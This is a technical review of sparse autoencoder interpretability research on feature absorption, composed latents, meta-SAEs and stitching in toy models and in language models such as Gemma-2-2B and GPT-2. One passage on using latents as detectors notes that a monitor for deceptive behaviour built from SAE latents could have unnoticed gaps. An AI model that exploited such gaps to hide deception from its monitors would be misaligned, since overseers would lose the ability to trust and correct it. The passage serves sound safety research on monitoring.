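We can use the L1 bound to calculate how much composed latents would reduce the L1 penalty. If A and B vary in strength, their sums can point in any direction within a quarter circle. With only the two separate latents, the L1 is up to 41% above the bound. One composed latent halfway between them reduces the worst case to 8%, and three evenly spaced composed latents reduce it to 2%. The first composed latent gives most of the benefit, so later ones are less likely to take the place of latents for rare features.

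Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, study a more general version of this problem. They treat SAE training as allocating latents to features. An ordinary feature needs only one latent, so a wider SAE would find more features, in order of frequency. But some features may take a continuous range of directions, such as the points on a circle. An SAE trained on a circle can keep lowering its loss by using more latents, each covering a shorter arc.

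In a simulation by Michaud and colleagues, one very common feature of this kind takes up nearly all the latents, and an SAE with 100 million latents finds only 3 million features. The simulation assumes that the loss on the common feature falls slowly as it gets more latents, so giving it another one remains worthwhile. The researchers don't know whether real features behave this way. When they trained SAEs on artificial data in which the strength varied as well as the direction, the loss stopped improving after about two latents per dimension.

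The one-layer encoder may explain this. In a comment on his post, Till notes that an SAE with a latent for every direction couldn't stop its latents from firing on nearby directions unless all inputs had the same magnitude. The same limitation applies to a latent for "A and B". Suppose it must not fire when A or B occurs alone, at any strength up to 1. Its encoder computes u·a + v·b + c, where a and b are the strengths of A and B, so u + c, v + c and c must all be zero or negative. The latent therefore can't fire on any pair with a + b ≤ 1. If both strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it misses half of the pairs.

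The sparsity penalty should therefore favor composition most for features that have a roughly fixed strength when present. The budget calculation assumes fixed strengths, so it gives an upper estimate of the pressure toward composition.

Till also uses his argument to reinterpret feature splitting. In a narrow SAE, Bricken and colleagues found a latent for "the" in mathematical prose. In a wider one, they found separate latents for "the" in texts about complex analysis and in texts about topology and abstract algebra. They took this as a sign that the network has very fine-grained features. Till suggests that the network may instead have separate features for "the", mathematical prose and topology, and that the wider SAE has room for more of their combinations. Both explanations predict the same latents, so finding them doesn't show which explanation is right.

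### The experiment with two shapes and two colours

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested the argument on the smallest possible version of the coloured shapes. Every input has one of two shapes and one of two colours, and all four combinations are equally common. They first trained a small network to compress four features, the two shapes and the two colours, into two dimensions and then recover them. The network put the two shapes at opposite ends of one axis and the two colours at opposite ends of a perpendicular axis, so the four combinations lie along the diagonals.

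They then trained SAEs on the two-dimensional activations, using a range of learning rates and L1 penalties. Each SAE had four latents, enough to represent either the individual features or their combinations. In the first dataset, where an input's shape and colour always had the same strength, the SAEs mostly learned combinations. Only one of five SAEs trained with the same settings had any latents for individual features.

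In the second dataset, the two strengths varied independently between 0 and 1. Nearly all the SAEs learned the four combinations, and more cleanly than before, although Anders and colleagues had expected the variation to make combinations less prominent. In a third dataset, 75% of inputs had only a shape or only a colour. More of the SAEs then found individual features, but many still didn't, and no learning rate or penalty reliably fixed this. Till's proposed remedy, a penalty on similar decoder directions, didn't help here either.

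Two commenters on the post objected that the SAEs hadn't failed. One argued that the data contain no information about which axes the experimenters had in mind, because the same points in the plane could have come from features along the diagonals. In this view, the SAEs found four directions that describe the points well.

The other commenter argued that the data favour the diagonals. In the first dataset, every point lies on one of them. If both strengths are A, the L1 penalty is 2A for individual features and only √2·A for combinations. He said the second dataset has the same problem because its points fill a square, whose main directions are its diagonals.

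Anders accepted the criticism of the first dataset. He wrote that its real features were the combinations, so the SAEs were not really composing anything. He wished he had gone straight to the second dataset, and he no longer thought that two sets of mutually exclusive features were the best way to study the problem.

Both objections are only partly right about the second dataset. The variance of a square is the same in every direction, so its diagonals are not main directions in the usual statistical sense. The data also contain information about the original axes. The shape's strength and the colour's strength are independent, whereas a point that is far out on one diagonal can't be far out on the other. A method that looked for independent strengths could therefore find the intended features.

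An L1 penalty creates a different incentive. The table gives the average L1 norm of each code for the three datasets, assuming exact reconstruction and features of equal length.

| Dataset | Latents for individual features | Latents for combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Equal strengths | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Independent strengths | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 75% of inputs with one feature | 0.63 | 0.77 |

Only the result in the second row still holds. Shape and colour vary independently, yet L1 favours their combinations by about 6%, and the SAEs learned those combinations. This supports the claim that a sparsity penalty can favour composition, though the advantage is small. The setting is also unusual because two shapes and two colours give four parts and four combinations, so composed latents need no extra width. With n shapes and n colours, there are 2n parts and n² combinations, and Anders and colleagues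 expect SAEs to find the individual features when n is large.

When a feature occurs alone, however, diagonal latents have a higher L1 penalty (third row), because the SAE has to activate two of them and let the unwanted parts cancel. Latents for individual features have the lower average penalty once about 22% of inputs have only one feature. If an SAE still learns combinations when 75% of inputs have only one feature, it has missed the solution with the lower penalty, so the L1 penalty can't explain why it learned them.

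Till noticed a similar problem in the first dataset. The best solution there has latents exactly on the diagonals, but few of the SAEs came close to it. He suggested that such small SAEs may easily get stuck in poor solutions. Anders replied that larger SAEs seemed to do better in preliminary tests.

### Larger toy models

Another commenter pointed to an earlier experiment with many more features, described in Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. The experiment used artificial activations with twice as many features as dimensions. Some features were more common than others, and random correlations made some pairs more likely to occur together. With a suitable L1 penalty, the SAE recovered almost all the features, even with up to eight times as many latents as features.

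This is good evidence that SAEs don't always learn combinations instead of individual features, but much weaker evidence about whether they learn combinations in addition to individual features. Conjecture measured success by finding the most similar latent for each true feature and averaging the similarities. Other latents didn't affect the score, so an SAE with one clean latent per feature and hundreds of composed ones would have scored perfectly. Anders raised a related concern that an average over all features could hide a few strongly correlated pairs.

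*Broken Latents* (December 2024), a follow-up to the absorption paper, examines the individual latents of SAEs that are too wide or too narrow. Its first experiment uses four perpendicular features that fire independently, each on 20% of inputs and always at strength 1. The SAE has eight latents, twice as many as it needs. It learned all four features, but one of the spare latents became a composed latent for the first two. When both features occurred, this latent fired in place of their individual latents. Of the other three spare latents, one duplicated an existing latent and two never fired.

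The SAE merged two features here even though they were uncorrelated. Two features that each occur on 20% of inputs will occur together on 4% by chance, and that was enough to make a spare latent useful. One composed latent reduces the average L1 only slightly, from 0.80 to about 0.78. The SAE also left much of the possible gain unused, since only one of the six pairs among the four features got a latent.

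When each latent had to use the same direction for its encoder and decoder, the SAE learned exactly one latent per feature and left the rest unused. A latent for "A without B", as in absorption, needs different encoder and decoder directions, so this constraint rules it out.

Researchers don't know how many features a language model has, but *Broken Latents* argues that SAEs trained on language models almost certainly have too few latents. Its experiments on this case use 20 features and an SAE with five latents. When the features were independent, the SAE learned the five with the largest product of frequency and squared strength, as expected if reconstruction error determines which features get a latent.

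The result changed when the experimenters introduced correlations by making one of the five chosen features the parent of two others, so that it was present whenever either of them was. The SAE, again with matching encoder and decoder directions, then used only two latents for mixtures of these three features. The freed latent represented a feature that had previously been left out.

Till feared the reverse. In his example, an extra latent for a combination takes the place of a rare feature, whereas here the SAE merged three features into two latents and gained room for another. Both happen because the SAE puts its latents where they reduce the loss most. But they need different diagnoses, because the merging in the narrow SAE is hedging, which doesn't require sparsity pressure.

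Mixed latents of this second kind may be detectable from how strongly they fire. In a related run, each fired strongly when its main feature was present and weakly when only the parent was, so its activation strengths formed several separate peaks. The researchers have had little success using these peaks to correct SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2b, possibly because the peaks overlap in those SAEs.

### Does training reach these solutions?

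The calculations compare the losses of possible SAEs, but the experiment by Anders and colleagues suggests that training doesn't always find the one with the lowest loss. Plascencia (2026) reports a much larger discrepancy in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*. The artificial activations have 256 features in 64 dimensions, with about eight features present at a time. Some features are independent and others form parent-child pairs, in proportions that vary between runs.

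Plascencia cites a theoretical result that, for a single parent-child pair, the best dictionary has one latent for the parent and one for the joint direction of both features, which is full absorption. None of the 200 SAEs he trained recovered all 256 features, even when there were no such pairs, and none had a latent that closely matched a mixture of two features, even when there were many. Training for twice as long made no difference in the setting where he tried it, and another 3,300 SAEs trained with a more common procedure gave the same result.

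The SAEs reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, but used 12 to 28 times as many latents per input as there were features present. The sparsity penalty can't account for this many. In 64 dimensions, a code with at most 64 active latents can always reach the lowest possible loss for a given decoder. The SAEs with 256 latents activated about 75 to 123 on average, although some of these activations may have been negligible, because Plascencia counted anything above 0.00000001. Either the encoder couldn't compute a sparser code or training didn't find it.

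It is unclear why these SAEs did so much worse than Conjecture's. Plascencia's activations have four times as many features as dimensions, while Conjecture's have twice as many, and the higher ratio makes the features harder to separate. He also only tried penalties up to 0.01, while Conjecture's worked best between 0.03 and 0.3. But the two losses may be scaled differently, and in Plascencia's main comparison the match with the true features got worse as the penalty rose from 0.003 to 0.01.

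His definition of merging is also strict. A latent counts as merged only if two features account for nearly all of its direction, which excludes one that mixes five or ten. The latents could therefore still be mixtures even though he found no merged pairs. The typical feature had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to 0.7 with its closest latent.

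## How is absorption detected in language models, and how common is it?

In a toy model, the experimenter knows which features are present in every activation, so it is easy to see when a latent fails to activate on a feature it should track. Researchers don't have this information for a language model, so to detect absorption they need a general concept that they can label correctly on every token and that the model clearly represents.

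Chanin and colleagues tested for absorption using the first letter of a word. A program can label every token in the vocabulary from its spelling, without human judgement or borderline cases. Words and first letters also form a hierarchy, with each word as a child of its first letter. Gemma-2-2B names the first letter reliably for both short and long tokens, although it gets worse at spelling out the whole token as tokens get longer.

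### How well do single latents track letters?

The test uses tokens made up of English letters, with or without a leading space. Each prompt gives a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and ends with an unfinished one, such as "dog has the first letter:", which the model should complete with D. Chanin and colleagues record the activation at the unfinished example's word token, here "dog", and train a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the tokens. They evaluate the probes and the SAEs on the remaining 20%.

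The SAEs come from Gemma Scope, an open collection that Google DeepMind trained on every layer of the model. Chanin and colleagues use all the SAEs that have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents and were trained on the residual stream, which carries information from layer to layer. For each letter, they pick the latent whose encoder direction is most similar to the probe. One latent is usually clearly more similar than the rest, and picking the latent that best predicts the letter on its own instead gives nearly identical results.

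No SAE matches the probes at identifying first letters. In SAEs with a low L0, letter latents tend to have high precision but low recall. In SAEs with a high L0, they catch most words that start with their letter but also fire on many that don't. Average F1 is highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12, and 50 to 100 in layers 13 to 25. The best L0 also varies by letter, and rare letters such as z do best at the lowest L0, so Chanin and colleagues warn against inferring an optimal L0 from the averages.

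Absorption can explain why a latent misses words but not why it fires on the wrong ones, and F1 combines both kinds of error. The "starts with S" latent described earlier has an F1 of 0.81. A latent with that score could have perfect precision and miss 32% of the words that start with S, or it could fire on every such word and be wrong 32% of the times it fires.

### The token "short"

Latent 6510, the "starts with S" latent, comes from an SAE on layer 3 with an L0 of 59. It does not fire on the token "short", but latent 1085 does. The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe. This overlap is small but unlikely to be chance, since two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in magnitude.

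The overlap doesn't show that the model uses latent 1085's component along the S direction. The model may instead compute the first letter from its representation of the word "short".

Chanin and colleagues test this by ablation. They set one latent's activation to zero, leave the rest of the model's activation unchanged, and measure the effect on the answer. Their metric is the logit (the model's raw score) of the correct letter minus the average logit of the other 25 letters.

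Ablating latent 1085 reduces the lead of S by more than 6 logits, which divides its odds relative to a typical other letter by at least 400. No other latent has an effect close to 0.5. The researchers then remove the probe direction from 1085's decoder and repeat the ablation, which now deletes everything 1085 writes except its S component, and the effect disappears. The model therefore gets the S in "short" from that small component, not from the rest of what 1085 writes.

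### From one case to a rate

To measure how often this happens, Chanin and colleagues define an absorption rate, which they compute for each letter in four steps.

1. Find the letter's main latents. They rank latents by how useful they are for predicting the letter, then train a probe on the best one, the best two, and so on. This is called k-sparse probing. An additional latent joins the main set if it raises F1 by more than 0.03.
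2. Collect the false negatives, which are tokens where all the main latents are silent but the ordinary linear probe gets the letter right. If there are more than 200, they use a random sample of 200.
3. Estimate how much ablating each latent would affect the model's answer on those tokens. They use integrated gradients, an approximation that avoids a separate run for every latent.
4. Count a token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.

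The rate is then

absorption rate = absorbed tokens / tokens that the probe classifies correctly

The first step keeps harmless splitting from being counted as absorption. The letter L has separate uppercase and lowercase latents. Adding the second latent raises F1 by about 0.08, and each latent after that adds less than 0.01. For N, each additional latent adds less than 0.01, so N has a single main latent.

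The absorption rate can be lower than the share of tokens that the main latents miss. Suppose the probe recognises 1,000 tokens that start with S, and the main latents miss 300 of them. If 40 of 200 tokens sampled from those 300 pass the last step, then about 60 of the 300 are absorbed. The absorption rate is therefore about 6% of the 1,000 tokens, although the main latents miss 30%.

Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting examples. They expect similar results with an F1 threshold from 0.01 to 0.05, a cosine threshold from 0 to 0.05, and a lead from 0.5 to 3.0. Passing the cosine threshold is weak evidence of absorption, since about one in nine random directions in a space of this size would pass it. They use this threshold mainly to save computation, and the evidence for absorption comes from the ablation.

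### Which SAEs absorb more?

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope. The rate is higher in SAEs that are wider or have a lower L0. Both trends fit the incentive described earlier. A wider SAE has more latents for individual words, any of which can absorb the letter's direction, and a lower L0 increases the benefit of activating one fewer latent. Splitting, measured by the number of main latents per letter, also becomes more common as L0 falls.

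The absorption rate shows no clear pattern across layers. It varies widely between letters, and different SAEs absorb different letters, so an SAE's average rate is a poor guide to whether a particular latent is reliable.

To check whether absorption was specific to Gemma Scope, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on the first eight layers of two other small open models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. They also trained TopK SAEs on the Llama model, and found absorption in all three sets of SAEs. The TopK result is useful because those SAEs learned from real activations, whereas the toy experiment without an L1 penalty depended on a carefully chosen budget.

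In another experiment, they tried to change the model's answer by switching off the latent for the correct letter and switching on the latent for a different one. With the best SAEs, in layers 7 to 9, this often worked. But the averages hid large differences between tokens, with some changing completely and others not at all. The edits also worked better with 16,000 latents than with 65,000. Absorption could explain both observations, because switching off a letter's latent has no effect on a token where it was already off. But the experiment doesn't show that the tokens that resisted editing were the absorbed ones.

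### Does the rate understate absorption?

Chanin and colleagues think their absorption rate is probably an underestimate, because they designed it to count only clear cases. It misses a token if two latents share the absorbed direction, since neither then has a dominant effect. It also misses partial absorption, where the main latent still fires weakly. In the toy model, partial absorption appeared as soon as the parent feature's strength varied, so it may well be common in real SAEs.

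The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. Around layer 18, the model copies the first letter from the word to the end of the prompt, where it produces the answer. Ablating a latent at the word's position then has little effect, whether or not absorption occurs there.

The absorption rate may also understate the problem because it counts each token in the vocabulary once, however often the token appears in ordinary text. SAEs are more likely to have separate latents for common words, so a letter latent could miss a larger share of the words in running text than of the tokens in the vocabulary.

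The first step of the method may cause some overcounting, though. Suppose an SAE has a latent for words that start with "sch". If it raises the F1 for S by less than 0.03, it doesn't join the main latents, and the words it covers can count as absorbed, even though many people would call this a sensible split. The distinction between splitting and absorption therefore depends partly on how many words the latent covers, not only on whether a person would find the exception arbitrary.

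### Counting partial absorption

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of eight tests for comparing SAEs, replaces the ablation with a projection onto the probe direction. In some of the SAEs inspected, most absorption was partial or involved several absorbing latents, and the original rate doesn't count either kind.

Let p be the probe direction, with length 1. If a latent fires at strength z and has the unit decoder direction w, it contributes z·(w·p) of the letter's direction to the reconstruction. Let M be the total contribution of the main latents, and A the total of all positive contributions from other latents. The score for a token is

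absorption score = A / (A + M)

This applies if the probe classifies the token correctly and M is smaller than the projection of the model's own activation onto p. If M is at least that large, the score is zero. The SAE's overall score is the average over all tokens that the probe classifies correctly. (Karvonen and colleagues report one minus this average, so that higher numbers are better.)

We can apply the formula to the toy SAEs from earlier, using the parent's direction in place of the probe. All three rows are for inputs with both features present.

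| Toy case | M | A | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's strength varies, now 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Parent's strength varies, now 0.75 | 0 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Child sometimes occurs alone | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The original rate could include only the second row, where the parent's latent doesn't activate at all. The new score also covers the other two rows, where it equals δ, the degree of absorption in the proof.

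Dropping the ablation makes the test faster and lets it work at every layer, but also removes the evidence that the model uses the absorbed direction. The "short" experiment ruled out the possibility that the model gets the letter from the rest of the word's vector, but a projection can't rule this out.

The score is also quite inclusive. The method has optional limits on how similar an absorbing latent must be to the probe, how much absorbing latents must contribute, and how many can count, but Karvonen and colleagues set all three so that they exclude nothing. Any active latent with a positive projection onto the probe therefore counts. Half of all random directions would have a positive projection, so some of the score may come from ordinary interference between features. This makes the score better suited to comparing SAEs than to estimating what share of words is absorbed.

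Even so, the comparisons support the earlier trends. Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs, with 4,000 to 65,000 latents. Absorption increased with width in every design, though only slightly in one built to learn several levels of generality. It also increased with width in Gemma Scope SAEs of up to a million latents, on both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. A higher L0 reduced absorption. Interference is unlikely to explain this reduction, because more active latents should produce more chance overlaps.

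The patterns differed substantially on Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to its weaker representations of concepts such as spelling. The test requires a model that represents first letters well, since otherwise there is little to absorb.

In the same comparisons, wider autoencoders had better automated interpretability scores but worse absorption. In the interpretability test, a language model describes a latent from texts where it fires, then predicts which of 14 new passages, which can be 128 tokens long, will activate it. If a "starts with S" latent doesn't fire on "short" but fires on another word in the same passage, a prediction that the passage activates it still counts as correct. A latent can therefore score well even if it fails to fire on many words that fit its description.

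Reconstruction scores don't reveal absorption either, because they average over all latents. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) point out in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* that a score can be nearly perfect even when some latents behave incorrectly, as long as the others compensate.

### Other concepts and other models

Most later measurements still use first letters. *Tree SAE* (2026) keeps the F1 threshold of 0.03 for splitting and counts a latent as representing a letter only if its F1 is above 0.4. Gupte and colleagues use the SAEBench version of the test to study how pruning a model, which removes some of its weights, affects SAEs. They apply it to all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B and to Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. These studies extend the test to more models, but the largest has only about 9 billion parameters.

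*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* uses two-letter prefixes as the children, so that "st" is a child of "s". It reports absorption on 35% of one letter's tokens. A figure for one letter can't serve as an estimate for SAEs in general, especially since rates vary so much between letters. The paper also argues that labels and latent activations are enough to measure absorption without a probe. But a probe is still useful, because without one, an inactive latent could mean that the model doesn't represent the letter on that token.

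*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) measures absorption for families of related concepts in GPT-2 and reports less of it in a modified SAE than in standard ones. This implies that standard SAEs also absorb concepts other than letters.

Dalili and Mahdavi attribute related failures to features with several dimensions rather than to hierarchy. In Mistral-7B, the activations for month names form a ring, which a single direction can't represent. They found 77 latents in a standard SAE that respond to month names, and they argue that an SAE needs many directions to cover such a feature if only a few latents can fire at once. A general latent may therefore fail to fire on some members of such a concept even without a parent-child relation. A high absorption score wouldn't distinguish between the two causes.

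Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, study SAEs trained on visual data. Their example of a parent and child is "tennis" and "tennis racket". They measure absorption in two ways that don't require labels:

- To detect complete absorption, they measure how often the parent's latent fires when the child's latent does. In a good hierarchy, the parent's latent should always fire too.
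- To detect a "soft" form, they take all images that activate at least one of the parent's children. They then check whether the parent's latent fires more strongly when its most active child does. If it fires more weakly, the child is suppressing it.

They find that both forms systematically damage the hierarchies in current SAEs. This is the best evidence here that absorption isn't specific to language. But the method requires knowing which latents are parents and which are children, and some ways of identifying them rely on which latents fire together. A completely absorbed parent latent never fires together with its child's latent, so these approaches could leave the pair out of the hierarchy and miss the worst cases.

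Absorption occurs across several model families and SAE designs and, to some extent, across kinds of data. How often it occurs outside spelling is much less certain. First letters may be an unusually severe case, because a word never occurs without its first letter and each letter is the parent of many words. Most concepts are more loosely related, and in the toy model absorption weakened when the child could occur without its parent.

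### Using a latent as a detector

Absorption makes a detector's mistakes hard to predict from the latent's apparent meaning. Latent 6510 appears to mean "starts with S", which gives no reason to expect it to miss "short". The mistakes are also likely to recur. Latent 6510 will keep missing "short" as long as latent 1085 activates in its place, and running the detector on more text won't help.

Lowering the detection threshold helps only with partial absorption, since a completely absorbed latent has an activation of exactly zero. The absorbing latents can also be added to the detector, but once it includes the main latents for a letter, each further latent typically improves its F1 by less than 0.01, so catching the missed cases could take many latents. Finding those latents also requires labels, and anyone with labels can train a linear probe, which did better than the letter latents in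 every SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested.

Researchers can find the exceptions in spelling because they have a complete set of labels, but nobody has one for a concept such as deceptive behaviour, so a monitor for it could have similar gaps that go unnoticed. Chanin and colleagues suggest looking for latents whose encoder and decoder directions differ as they do in the toy model, which wouldn't require labels. They caution that such differences may have other causes, so this method could identify latents worth checking but couldn't confirm absorption.

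## Are the latents found in language models composed, and is that a mistake?

Composition leaves traces in an SAE's decoder directions. If an SAE has one latent for blue squares and another for blue circles, both directions contain "blue", and a method that compares directions across the whole SAE could pick out what they share. Unlike finding absorption, this doesn't require labels that show when a latent should have fired.

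*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) makes this comparison with a second SAE, called a meta-SAE. A meta-SAE learns to reconstruct the decoder directions of an ordinary SAE instead of a model's activations, with each direction as one training example. Its latents are called meta-latents.

### Splitting "Einstein" into parts

The ordinary SAE in this experiment has 49,152 latents and reads layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The meta-SAE has only 2,304 meta-latents, and on average it uses four of them to rebuild each decoder direction. These are three of the results:

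| Latent | Its meta-latents |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | Science; fame; outer space; Germany; electricity; an initial capital E |
| Rugby | Sports activities; sports leagues; Ireland; an initial R |
| Android operating system | Mobile phones; operating systems; Californian cities |

The meta-SAE explains 55% of the variance of the decoder directions. The best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of a random vector with GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, so the latents share a lot of structure. The remaining 45% of the variance may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists.

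Leask and colleagues also tested whether a latent's meta-latents make sense as its parts. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, descriptions of the meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of a sample of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. The four wrong options were random latents, so "sports activities" alone would usually be enough to identify a latent for rugby. The score therefore shows that the meta-latents are on topic, but not that they cover everything the latent represents.

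A "blue square" latent is composed in the sense used here, because blue things and squares can each occur without the other. "Einstein" is different because Einstein is always a German-born physicist, which makes "German" and "physicist" parents of "Einstein". If the general latents for those two properties don't fire on his name, the Einstein latent is absorbing both parents, much as the "short" latent absorbs "starts with S". A meta-SAE can't be used to check whether this happens, because it is trained only on decoder directions, which don't show when each latent fires.

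### Moving latents between SAEs

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They use the meta-SAE results as evidence that latents aren't atomic. To test completeness, they developed a method called stitching and applied it to eight SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304.

They take a latent from a wider SAE, add what it writes to the reconstruction of a narrower SAE, and measure the error. If the error falls, they call the latent novel, because it supplies information the narrower SAE lacked. If the error rises, they call it a reconstruction latent, because the narrower SAE was already writing that information and the reconstruction now contains it twice.

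Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so the researchers classify a latent as novel if its decoder direction has a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every decoder direction in the narrower SAE. For two Gemma Scope SAEs, the best threshold was lower, at about 0.4. Reconstruction latents have to replace latents in the narrower SAE, so the researchers link all pairs above the threshold and swap whole linked groups. For example, three specific latents might replace one general latent.

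Novel latents were common. The SAE with 1,536 latents has 657 that are novel relative to the one with 768, and adding all of them to the smaller SAE reduces its error by almost 10%, about half the difference in error between the two SAEs. One of the novel latents responds to "make sure". The smaller SAE has no similar latent, and its error rises by 0.59 on tokens where this latent fires, twice the rise in the larger SAE.

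The evidence for composition comes from the swaps. In some linked groups, one latent in the narrower SAE splits into several in the wider one, which is ordinary splitting. In others, a single latent in the wider SAE links to several in the narrower one, as "blue square" would link to "blue" and "square". Swapping almost always lowers L0, as expected from the sparsity argument. Its effect on reconstruction is less clear. According to the main text, reconstruction improves on average, but according to a caption in the appendix, the error generally rises.

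The six widest SAEs all have the same sparsity penalty, and their L0 stays between 42 and 44 even though width grows 32-fold. Novel latents raise L0 and swaps lower it, so the two effects could roughly cancel out.

The threshold of 0.7 makes it hard to say how many latents are composed. A direction halfway between two perpendicular directions has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each, which only just counts as a match. With three equal perpendicular parts, the similarity is 0.58, so the latent would count as novel. The Einstein latent, the main example of a latent that breaks down into familiar parts, would also count as novel relative to the SAE with 3,072 latents, because its closest match there has a similarity of only 0.39. It may be partly composed and partly novel, since its meta-latents don't account for its whole direction.

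Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a complete set of atomic latents, and recommend choosing the width to suit the task. When they used single latents as classifiers, the relation between width and accuracy varied by dataset. They studied only two language models and no very large SAEs.

### Are the meta-latents the true units?

The meta-SAE is under the same sparsity pressure as the SAE it decomposes, so it should also tend to learn combinations. The meta-latents are therefore not necessarily the units the network works with.

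Suppose an SAE has nine composed latents, one for each combination of three shapes and three colours. Each decoder direction is an equal mixture of one shape and one colour. A meta-SAE with six meta-latents can rebuild all nine directions exactly by learning the three shapes and three colours and using two at a time. With nine meta-latents, it can copy the nine directions and use one at a time, which lowers its L1 from 1.41 to 1.

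The parts appear in the first case only because the meta-SAE is too narrow to copy the combinations. The GPT-2 meta-SAE is also narrow, with about one meta-latent for every 21 latents. An ordinary SAE of similar width finds much the same directions. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from an ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction got only slightly worse. Narrow SAEs can also mix features together, a problem called hedging, so the meta-latents could be mixtures too.

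An ordinary SAE is trained on common concepts far more often than rare ones, whereas a meta-SAE is trained on every decoder direction equally often, however rarely the corresponding latent fires. Meta-latents may therefore describe rare concepts more precisely than an ordinary SAE of the same width would, and common concepts less precisely. This difference affects which parts the method finds, but it gives no reason to think they are closer to the network's own parts.

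*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) states the underlying problem in general terms. Suppose a set of directions A and strengths z produces the data as y = Az. For any invertible matrix M,

y = Az = (AM)(M⁻¹z)

so the directions AM with the strengths M⁻¹z fit equally well. To get a unique answer, one normally requires the strengths to be sparse. A second sparse decomposition makes this assumption again, so it can't provide independent evidence that the assumption picks out the right units.

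A shared direction also doesn't prove that the network built a concept from parts. If the network has a separate feature for Einstein that later layers should treat much like other physicists, it would be useful to store that feature close to theirs. A meta-SAE would then find "physicist" in it even though the network hadn't built it from parts. The shared direction can also be a loose association. In the Android example, "Californian cities" is presumably related to Android through technology companies, but it is hardly a component of the idea of an operating system.

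EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, takes the meta-SAE results as a sign that latents can be somewhat arbitrary. It suggests that if several patterns of absorption give similar losses, SAEs may learn different latents from the same data. Leask and colleagues found less variation than this might suggest. When they compared SAEs of the same width, 94% of the latents had a match above 0.7. But stability doesn't show that the latents are right, because if a particular combination lowers the loss, training favors it in every run.

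### A task with known parts

A better test uses parts that researchers have identified without an SAE. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". Earlier research had traced how the model does this and found three attributes that matter: the name that is the answer, the name that occurs twice, and which of the two comes first.

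Makelov and colleagues use these attributes to build a supervised dictionary, a set of directions computed from labelled examples. For each value of an attribute, such as "the answer is Mary", they average the activations of all sentences with that value and subtract the overall average. An activation is then approximately

h ≈ average + v(answer is Mary) + v(John is repeated) + v(answer comes first)

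To change the answer, they subtract one name's vector and add another's, leaving the other two vectors alone. They then check whether the model's prediction is the same as when they insert the real activation from a sentence with the new name. In an earlier version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) report agreement above 80% for edits of all three attributes. (The test is less informative for the repeated name, where predictions often agree without any edit.)

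The model's attention heads, which move information between tokens, also seem to use these parts separately. How much a head attends to an earlier token depends on the dot product of a query vector from the current token and a key vector from the earlier one. If both vectors are sums of attribute vectors, the dot product splits into one term for each pair of attributes. Makelov and colleagues split the dot product this way for a head that helps select the answer. Only the terms that paired an attribute with itself contributed much, such as the repeated name in the query with the repeated name in the key.

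They also built a composed dictionary, with separate vectors for "the answer is Mary and comes first" and "the answer is Mary and comes second". This dictionary can reproduce the simpler one exactly, by adding half of the position vector to each name vector. It can also capture effects specific to a particular combination of name and position, but these effects were small, since the simpler dictionary explained between 91% and 100% of the variance in the composed dictionary's reconstructions, depending on the part of the model.

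The choice of parts still matters. Vectors for the first, second and third name in the sentence look just as natural, but they approximated the model's behaviour poorly.

### How the SAEs compare

Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs on activations from the same sentences and edited an activation by removing one latent and adding another. SAEs with an ordinary L1 penalty did much worse than the supervised dictionary, but two newer designs, TopK and gated SAEs, came close to it. The 2024 version of the paper, which didn't include the newer designs, concluded that SAEs fall short. L1 SAEs trained on general text did worse still, and they often had to change 32 or more latents to get a noticeable effect.

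This is encouraging for SAEs, but the researchers knew there were three attributes when they set the TopK SAEs to use three active latents. For most of what a language model does, nobody knows how many attributes there are.

Edits can also succeed when an SAE has no separate latent for each attribute. Makelov and colleagues describe an SAE with one latent for every combination of the three attributes, about 100,000 in all. Only one latent would need to be active per sentence, and swapping it would change the answer perfectly. But the swap would also replace everything else in the activation. To detect this, they measured how much of the original activation each edit removed.

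Their SAEs didn't go to that extreme. The latents mostly resembled an arrangement in which each latent covers a small group of names, the groups overlap, and several active latents together identify one name. Such a latent represents neither a single name nor a combination of properties, but the latents as a set can still be useful for editing.

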